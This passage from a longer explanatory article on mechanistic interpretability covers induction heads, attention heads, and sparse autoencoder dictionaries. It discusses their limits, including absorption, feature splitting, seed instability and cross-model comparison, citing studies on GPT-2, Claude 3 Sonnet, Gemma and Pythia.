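Attention heads bring in information from earlier text. The best-understood kind is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. It continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a story mentions "Professor Zelkova", and the word "Professor" occurs again much later. If we treat each word as a single token, the mechanism works as follows.

1. At the first "Zelkova", a head in an early layer attends to the position just before it and copies information about that token into the residual stream. The position now holds a record that the token before it was "Professor".
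2. At the second "Professor", the induction head, which sits in a later layer, scores the earlier positions. It gives a high score to a position whose record matches the current token, so it attends to "Zelkova".
3. The head copies "Zelkova" from that position to the current one, and this raises the probability that the model will predict "Zelkova" next.

The mechanism needs heads in two layers. Without the first head, the position of "Zelkova" would contain no information about the word before it, and the second head would have nothing to match. The third test requires this kind of explanation.

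Researchers can detect induction heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens, but on the second pass an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tracked these heads through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured how well a model uses context by how much better it predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. In small models without MLPs, their experiments also gave strong evidence that the heads caused most of the improvement. In larger models the evidence was mostly correlational.

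The same study found that some induction heads in a larger model not only repeated text but also attended to the corresponding word in a translation, or followed an abstract pattern across a list of examples. One could call this several jobs, or a single job of finding an earlier place that loosely resembles the current one and using what came after it. This choice is similar to the one between two triggers and a V shape.

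Other heads are harder to describe with a single role. In *Successor Heads* (2023), Rhys Gould and colleagues studied heads that move an item forward in an ordered series, for example from Monday to Tuesday. They found that one such head in Pythia-1.4B also helped form acronyms, copied tokens, and helped compare numbers. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Connor Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 model and estimated that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles. That estimate depends on their trained dictionary and on their judgement of which roles are related, so some of Cammarata's objections about neurons apply to it too.

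Their structure also gives us reason to expect heads to do more than neurons. A neuron can only scale one fixed vector, whereas a head in the smallest GPT-2 can write any combination of 64 independent directions. A head can therefore move quite different information on different occasions, which leaves more to explain away with a reinterpretation like the V-shape one.

Several heads can also share a job. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Several heads copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers switched those heads off, others that had contributed little took over part of the copying. Judging the first group only by the fall in performance would therefore underestimate what it normally does.

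*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) gives a case in which it is easier to describe a group of heads than each head separately. A head converts its score s for each earlier position j into a proportion:

proportion at j = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_k) over all available positions k)

The sum in the denominator makes each token's contribution depend on all the others. But some heads in the smallest GPT-2 spread their attention broadly, and their attention depends little on what the tokens are. For these heads, the sum stays close to a typical value as long as the kind of text does not change, so it can be estimated once from a sample text and treated as fixed. Each token then contributes separately, and the contributions of several heads add up to a single summary of the surrounding text. This approximation let the study search the weights for first-layer neurons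 that depend on context, and it found one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The neuron's function can be described in one sentence, but its input for that function comes from several heads at once.

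## What are features, and how are they found?

If single neurons make poor units, directions that combine several neurons, as *Zoom In* proposed, may work better. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent meaningful concepts, or features, as such directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) combined this hypothesis with the superposition hypothesis, which allows a network to use more directions than it has dimensions.

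If both hypotheses hold, the activations x at a token are approximately a sum of a few directions:

x ≈ b + f1d1 + f2d2 + f3d3 + …

Each d is a direction of length 1, each f is the strength of one feature at that token, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero, because any piece of text has only a few of the properties that text can have.

Some of the earliest evidence that models represent properties as directions came from word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for "man" from the one for "king", added the one for "woman", and got a vector close to "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction. A small model trained on moves in the board game Othello later seemed to be a counterexample, because researchers could not reliably find directions for the colour of the piece on each square. Neel Nanda then found directions for whether each piece belonged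 to the player about to move. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, regard this as a resolved counterexample. The case also shows that the hypothesis is hard to refute, because a researcher who finds no direction for a property may have picked the wrong property.

Researchers use the word "feature" in several ways. In *Zoom In*, a feature could be a single neuron. Bricken and colleagues allow any direction in the space of activations. Templeton and colleagues also use the word for each entry in a dictionary of directions learned by a second network. In an attribution graph, a feature is a node that influences other nodes. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as any subspace (a direction, a plane or something larger) and leaves experiments to establish whether it means anything. These differences matter because training a dictionary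 always produces entries, whether or not the original network uses those directions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls the learned entries "latents" and keeps "feature" for the concepts that supposedly make up the model's representations.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns the dictionary and the strengths together, without a list of concepts to look for. Its standard form is

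f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

1. The SAE subtracts b_dec, a learned constant, so that the dictionary only has to describe how x differs from a baseline.
2. The encoder W_enc has one row for each latent. The SAE uses each row to compute a weighted sum of the activations, adds an offset from b_enc, and sets negative results to zero. A negative offset acts as a threshold.
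3. The decoder W_dec has one column for each latent, and these columns are the dictionary's directions. The SAE multiplies each column by the strength of its latent, adds the results together and restores b_dec. This gives the reconstruction, x̂.
4. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the loss, which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength of the latents. The researchers choose λ, which sets the balance between the two.

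The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows the effect of each term. Suppose x is an arrow of length 1 pointing at one corner. The SAE can rebuild x with the latent for that corner at strength 1, or with the latents for the two neighbouring corners at strength 1.618 each, since their sideways parts cancel. The squared error is zero either way, but the penalty is λ in the first case and 3.236λ in the second, so training favours the single latent.

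The penalty also distorts the result. With one latent at strength f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the SAE gives a strength of 0.9 and underestimates the feature by 10%. The penalty can also favour combining two neighbouring features that often occur together. Two latents at strength 1 incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single extra latent pointing halfway between them incurs only 1.618λ. The SAE may therefore learn a latent for the pair even if the network represents the two features separately. SAEs have combined independent features in toy models, and McDougall and colleagues list it as an open question whether the same happens in language models.

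Newer variants change how the SAE decides which latents are active. A TopK SAE keeps the K strongest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty on strength. It also uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a difficult technical term. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves any value above the threshold unchanged. Its loss counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths. Both variants avoid the 10% underestimate but still have an incentive to merge features, because a merged feature uses one active latent instead of two.

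Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, addresses a related problem called absorption. A latent for cities may stop responding to Paris once the dictionary has a separate latent for Paris, because training favours using fewer latents. In Matryoshka training, the SAE must reconstruct the activations using only the first part of the dictionary, then using a larger part that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. This keeps the early latents general, because they must sometimes reconstruct the activations without the specialised ones.

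Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE over more powerful methods for finding a sparse combination because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the network could not access. An SAE's encoder does roughly what an MLP layer does, so if the encoder can read a feature, a layer of the network probably could too.

### 512 neurons and 4,096 latents

Anthropic's researchers first tried to train language models without superposition, and found that neurons could be polysemantic anyway. Bricken and colleagues explain this with a small example. Suppose four equally common features never occur together, each predicts a different next word, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the network predicts that feature's word perfectly and gives equal probability to the other three words the rest of the time, for an average loss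 of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the network always gives equal probability to two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Any pairing of the four features works equally well, so a neuron could acquire unrelated meanings this way, as well as through superposition or Cammarata's recursive generalization.

Bricken and colleagues used SAEs, an approach that Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed independently in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken's team studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion recorded activations, and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely.

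One of these latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The neuron whose activity most resembles the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so the latent doesn't just duplicate a single neuron. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is useful evidence because the SAE learns only from the activations, with no information about their effect on the output.

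The latent also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it did not respond to five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another latent responded to all five. Several latents represent Arabic, so the label "Arabic script" describes the text that activates this latent better than it predicts whether the latent will respond to a given piece of Arabic text.

To evaluate latents in general, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when a rater sees only their strongest examples. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents, compared with the 0 for neurons mentioned earlier. Latents also did better in automated tests, in which a language model used a label to judge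 whether a latent or neuron made a particular next token more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Anthropic said then that, for the first time, it felt the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was engineering rather than science.

### From top activations to a label in Claude 3 Sonnet

Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic's customers were already using. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. One well-known latent in the largest dictionary shows how researchers arrive at a label.

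1. They collected the 20 texts that activated the latent most strongly. All of them mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, which suggested the label.
2. They drew about 1,000 activations of every strength and asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the label fitted each one, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The strong activations fitted very well. The weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.
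3. They then tested new text. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In each example they showed, this latent was more active on average than any other. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text.
4. Finally, they turned the latent up far beyond its normal range, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

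Rating activations measures whether the concept is present when the latent is active (specificity). The Wikipedia test measures whether the latent is active when the concept is present (sensitivity). Sensitivity is harder to measure at scale because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. The researchers describe their multilingual test as a basic check and say they could not find a rigorous method that worked for many latents.

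Another latent shows how testing can correct a label. It responded to a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. This response fits at least three labels: a misspelling, a mistake in Python, or a mistake in any code. The latent also responded to the same bug in C and Scheme programs, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence about directions. It responded to division by zero too, where nothing is misspelled. The researchers concluded that it represents many kinds of error in code, although they suspect other latents represent errors too.

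Templeton and colleagues also compared latents with Sonnet's neurons. In a random sample of latents, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Random latents also received better automated scores than random neurons. But this comparison used labels for whole neurons, not the separate poles or traced connections that Cammarata and Tigges later used. It shows that latents were easier to label than neurons with 2024 methods, but not that neurons have no simpler description.

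### Gemma Scope 2

Outside researchers could not repeat the Sonnet experiments because Anthropic does not publish that model's weights. Google DeepMind has trained dictionaries for its Gemma models, whose weights are open. The latest collection dates from December 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a demo where anyone can browse the latents.

The collection covers every layer of Gemma 3 at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, in base and chat versions. Each layer has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. It also has transcoders, which are sparse networks that reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Most dictionaries have about 16,000 or 262,000 latents, and the largest have about a million. The SAEs use JumpReLU and a form of Matryoshka training, with an extra penalty on latents that are active too often. With a strong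 version of that penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

They checked each label by asking a model to use it to pick out the passages that activated the latent, much as Tigges and colleagues later did for neurons. Rarely active latents scored slightly better than frequently active ones. Larger dictionaries, and dictionaries that used more latents per token, rebuilt the activations more accurately without becoming noticeably harder to interpret.

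The team still reports no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also says the team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, although it hopes others will find the collection useful. Anthropic was right that engineering could scale the method from 512 neurons to large models, but this work has not shown how much of a model the latents describe.

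### What the dictionaries leave out

One measure of coverage is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error of the reconstruction divided by the same error for always guessing the average activation. The three Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average.

A small reconstruction error can matter a great deal if later layers depend on it, so researchers also replace the real activations with the reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Bricken and colleagues compared the resulting increase in prediction loss with the increase from setting the whole MLP layer to zero. By this measure, their main dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, and their largest, with 256 latents per neuron, recovered 94.5%. They warn that recovering the last few percent may require many more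 latents, because each rare feature contributes little.

The two measures can give different results. In Gemma 3, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction increased the prediction loss more than replacing MLP or attention outputs did, although the unexplained variance was roughly the same. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything later layers receive from earlier ones, while a single MLP or attention output is only one contribution to it. In a large model, even a modest increase in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. When OpenAI researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents in 2024, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

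In larger dictionaries, a larger share of the latents also goes unused. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest Sonnet dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with roughly 12 million live latents.

These did not cover everything Sonnet had learned. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another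 for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

Rare concepts do not seem to be the whole problem, so larger dictionaries may not fully solve it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) studied the error, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error and more than 90% of its size, which would not be possible if the error were random noise. Larger SAEs also struggled mostly with the same passages as smaller ones.

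The predictable half may consist partly of ordinary directions that the dictionary has not learned. According to Engels and Smith, the unpredictable half may be fundamentally different. They replaced the encoder's estimate of the active latents with a more careful search for each input, but this reduced the unpredictable half only very slightly, so the encoder's simplicity is unlikely to be the main cause. Using information from SAEs in earlier layers reduced it more, which suggests that some of the apparent error in one layer is left over from computations in previous layers.

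### One job and coverage

Features do well on the first test when they are strongly active but, like neurons, do worse when they are weakly active. When the Arabic latent was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. Templeton and colleagues suggest that weak activation may represent uncertainty or a related idea, that the SAE may have learned a slightly wrong direction, or that the label may be slightly wrong. They also observed that setting the weakest activations to zero can make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. That would make the failure less serious, but it wouldn't show what the weak activity is for.

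A good label also isn't enough to show that a latent plays a role in the network's computation. Joshi and colleagues point out that automated label scores can be high even on random structure. In an earlier, similar control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained a new SAE on the result. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of most of the others. A latent that responds to every instance of "file" is easy to label, so a high score may reflect regularities in the text rather than anything the network learned. The Arabic latent passes a stricter test, because switching it off impairs the model's predictions of Arabic in particular.

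Features only partly meet the requirement of coverage. Investigators can measure how much a dictionary leaves out, which they cannot do for a list of interesting neurons. But 79% and 94.5% are the shares recovered by all the latents, including those that nobody can explain. Measuring the share that the labels cover would require replacing every latent's activation with a value predicted from its label. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that doing this for 100,000 latents on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000. A layer's neurons together reproduce its output exactly, so a description in terms of neurons loses coverage only where the labels are wrong or incomplete. A description in terms of latents loses coverage both there and in the reconstruction.

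## Does every dictionary, and every model, yield the same features?

Anyone who purifies urease from jack beans gets the same protein, whichever method they use. If latents are units comparable to enzymes, two researchers who train dictionaries on the same model should get the same latents. But they may choose different dictionary sizes and different penalties for active latents, and they start training from different random numbers. The fifth test, recurrence, requires the same units to appear in other models, but comparisons between models are hard to interpret until we know how much dictionaries trained on a single model differ.

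### Larger dictionaries split features

Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responds to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary for the same model, three latents took its place: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The researchers called this feature splitting.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a simpler case in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, where one latent responds to tokens that start with a capital L and another to tokens that start with a lowercase l. The paper does not treat this kind of splitting as a problem, because both latents are easy to recognise and some questions need the finer distinction. Biochemists likewise distinguish several forms of hexokinase in the human body, but the number of those forms depends on human genes, while the number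 of L latents depends partly on dictionary size.

### A latent for S that skips "short"

Absorption is a worse problem. For example, a latent for cities may stop responding to Paris. The penalty on active latents is enough to cause this.

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activations for "sun" contain s, and those for "short" contain s + t. The table compares two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations for both words perfectly.

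| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the S latent | s | s |
| Direction of the "short" latent | t | (s + t)/√2 |
| Strengths on "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Penalty on "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

To turn off the S latent on "short", the encoder only has to compute s − t instead of s, which gives 1 for "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". If the SAE's sparsity penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths, it falls further, from two to one. This works because "short" never occurs without its S. If t sometimes occurred alone, the merged latent would add an S that wasn't there.

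Chanin and colleagues built a toy version in which the general feature is active on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. With these frequencies, absorption reduces the average penalty from 0.30λ to about 0.27λ. The reduction is small, but they prove that even partial absorption lowers the penalty, so training can move towards absorption gradually. The SAE recovered both features correctly when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbed version when one occurred only alongside the other.

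They then looked for the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs from Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope collection. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S". It had an F1 score of 0.81, where F1 combines false alarms and misses and a perfect classifier scores 1. The latent didn't activate on "short", although the model can spell the word. A latent for "short" activated instead. Its direction had a component along the S direction only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the S direction.

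To see whether the model used this contribution, the researchers asked it for the first letter of "short" and set latents to zero one at a time. Zeroing the "short" latent weakened the correct answer far more than zeroing any other. After they took the S direction out of that latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. A researcher who relied on the S latent would have missed that the "short" latent carried this information.

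Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some they trained on models from Meta and Alibaba. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those using fewer latents per token. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it includes only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent has a dominant effect. But all of these measurements concern first letters, and spelling is an unusual kind of knowledge.

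A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, found the S direction and did better than the latents of any SAE, so these results do not imply that the model lacks a feature for S. The failure is in the SAE method, which was supposed to find the feature without labels. This is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect deception, for example, because the latent could miss particular kinds of deception even if its strongest examples all look right.

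A penalty can also make a dictionary too general. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider activations that contain k related concepts, such as several fruits. Each fruit's direction is a shared fruit direction plus a part of its own with length α. With a separate latent for each fruit, the penalty is λk and there is no error. With one fruit latent, the penalty is only λ, but the error is α²k. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

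λ > α²k/(k − 1)

If α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and about 0.33 for four. At a penalty of 0.4, separate latents therefore give a lower loss for two fruits, and a single latent gives a lower loss for four. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although here the general concept absorbs the specific ones. In a small language model, Pythia-160m, the balance between general and specific directions followed the predicted order across new families of nouns, with correlations of magnitude 0.61 and 0.91 in two layers. They developed this measure of balance after family size dominated their preregistered measure, but they settled on it before testing the new families. If the formula carries over to larger models, a researcher's choice of λ partly determines whether the unit is "fruit" or "apple".

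*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka SAEs substantially reduced both splitting and absorption on a standard benchmark, but do not guarantee the same latents in every run. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) finds that Matryoshka SAEs can still show a soft form of absorption, which checking only whether a latent is on or off does not detect. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, for example, when the strength of the general feature varied slightly, its latent sometimes stayed on at 0.22 instead of 1. *C²R* (2026) argues that Matryoshka training worsens reconstruction, and instead penalises redundancy in the latents' activity directly. Both methods keep some pressure towards using few latents, which causes absorption.

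### Einstein in pieces

Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would converge on the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) made this hope precise in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by defining a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete, and atomic (no unit can be broken down into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding latents from a larger dictionary to it, a method called stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates information already there and should replace an old latent instead. The paper applies this test to eight dictionaries, all sparse autoencoders trained on the smallest GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Of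 the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's.

Researchers tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from a much smaller dictionary, using about four entries on average. It rebuilt the latent for Albert Einstein from entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the entries picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

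The penalty favours such combinations, as it did in the pentagon example. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary may have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one for a blue square. Its latents are more specific, but they are no closer to the network's own features.

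However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the pieces left out much of "Einstein". The study also covered only two models and no very large dictionaries. More fundamentally, an enzyme-level unit does not have to be atomic. Biochemists treat an enzyme as a unit even though it consists of amino acids, because the separate amino acids would not catalyse the reaction. The equivalent question for "Einstein" is whether later layers use the whole direction in a way that they do not use "scientist" and "Germany" separately, and decomposing the direction cannot answer it. The missing latents and the dependence on dictionary size are more serious problems, because they leave researchers with no reason to prefer one list of units to another.

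### The same activations and a different seed

Even two dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160m. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed, which determines the random starting numbers.

They paired the latents to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its two encoder directions and its two decoder directions each had a cosine of at least 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, while two random directions in a space this large are nearly always close to 90° apart. By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with only 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta.

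The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were meaningful. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Any single dictionary therefore probably misses some latents that researchers would find interpretable.

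Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers of that collection, and some of the agreement they found may come from the SAEs' shared starting weights.

The best reply comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of the smallest GPT-2, again changing only the starting numbers. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Paulo and Belrose's comparable figure was 42%, but they used a different model and dictionary size, and the 2026 paper's matching rule was looser because it used only the decoder directions.

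The average combines two distinct groups of latents. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the unstable ones being active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

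The unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time, which is possible because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. The researchers built an artificial example with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the latents for the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing.

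The type of SAE also makes a difference. These figures are for SAEs that use about 60 latents per token on the same GPT-2 layer:

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a strength penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible type of dictionary leaves the most variance unexplained. More training reduced the share of unstable latents in TopK dictionaries, but the share levelled off at about 8%. Pooling latents from several runs worked better. The researchers kept the latents most likely to reappear and built a new dictionary from them. After some further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary.

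This largely answers Paulo and Belrose for small models. Much of the disagreement between dictionaries concerns latents that do little, or different ways of dividing up the same space. But Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their latents as they grow, and the large dictionaries are the ones with latents for rare concepts. A low average effect is also weak evidence that a rarely active latent is unimportant, as it was for the neurons' weak activations.

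### Dictionaries for a network that has learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues showed with their shuffled one-layer model that an SAE can find easily labelled latents in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote and tested a description of each latent. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

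A random network can produce such latents because it still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a direction for a single word. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

The latents did differ in the range of tokens they responded to. In the trained networks, this range was wider in later layers, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random networks, latents even there responded to only one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues' label scores had favoured the trained model, and Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap between trained and random networks in their smaller models. They accept that some latents reflect learned computation, and that an SAE trained on a random network may accurately describe the little that such a network does. Their result therefore gives more reason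 to doubt label scores as evidence than to doubt the latents themselves.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control and measured how many latents reappeared with a new seed. Descriptions of latents from a random GPT-2 could again score highly, but very few of those latents reappeared, while many from the trained GPT-2 did. Reproducibility therefore showed a difference that the label scores could miss, at least in this one small model.

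### From one model to another

*Zoom In* claimed that similar features and circuits form in different networks. For neurons in language models, the evidence is mostly against this. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that were active on much the same inputs. Most of these recurring neurons had clear functions, such as responding to a particular letter or to a position in the text.

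This is some evidence against the view that neurons are the natural units, but it does not refute it. The comparison counts two neurons as the same only if their whole patterns of activity match. If neurons gain triggers one after another, as Cammarata proposes, two training runs could easily add different triggers to the same starting point. The networks would then have many of the same meanings, but in different combinations.

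Latents match better across models. Bricken and colleagues found a close match for their Arabic latent in a second one-layer model that had started from different random numbers. Junxuan Wang and colleagues later compared a transformer with Mamba, a type of language model that has no attention heads, and found that most latents in one had a similar latent in the other. Researchers have to match latents across models by when the latents are active, because their directions belong to different spaces. Simple latents match more easily by this measure. A latent for "file" will match a latent for "file" in almost any network, possibly including an untrained one, so researchers need the random control in these studies as well.

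A crosscoder avoids having to match two separate dictionaries. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2024. It reads the activations of two models on the same text and describes both with a single set of strengths, f, but with separate directions for each model:

x̂_A = W_A f + b_A

x̂_B = W_B f + b_B

The researchers count a latent as shared if its direction has a sizeable length in both models, and as specific to one model if its direction has almost no length in the other.

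The penalty can distort this comparison too. In the simplest case, it lowers every strength by λ/2, as in an ordinary SAE. If λ is 0.2, a concept with strength 1 in model A and 0.08 in model B comes out at 0.9 for A and zero for B. The concept then seems to exist only in A, although both models represent it. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed in 2025 that errors of this kind affected comparisons between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Crosscoders that limit the number of active latents, instead of penalising their strength, largely avoided these errors.

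### When do two models work the same way?

Two networks might carry out the same procedure with different parts, as two companies can follow the same accounting rules with different software. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test for this without first describing the procedure.

They first alter parts of each of two models that play no role in the task, producing variants that should still work the same way. They then test whether each model's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other model, allowing for any linear transformation between them. If the two models work differently, each should always be closer to its own variant, and the score, called congruity, is 0. If they work the same way, each should be closer to its own variant only half the time, and the score is 1.

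The researchers first tried this on a problem where they knew the answer. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and turned each program into 100 different transformers. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted its entries. Congruity was high between transformers that ran the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

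They then used the task in which a model must work out that John gave the drink to Mary. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models of two sizes and a different one in Pythia models of many sizes. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a procedure in a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

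The method still requires knowing which parts of the model matter for the task, because it has to leave those parts alone. Middling scores are also hard to interpret. For example, GPT-2 scored 0.48 when the researchers compared its ordinary next-word predictions with its ability to name parts of speech, which are quite different tasks. Even a score of 1 would not identify the units that carry out the procedure.

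### How much agreement can prove

Dictionaries can contain the same features and still be wrong. Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption, because all of them were trained to use few latents. If 96 SAEs each learned an S latent that doesn't activate on "short", that latent would count as perfectly stable. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, has no random seed and normally returns the same directions every time, but this does not make those directions the network's working parts.

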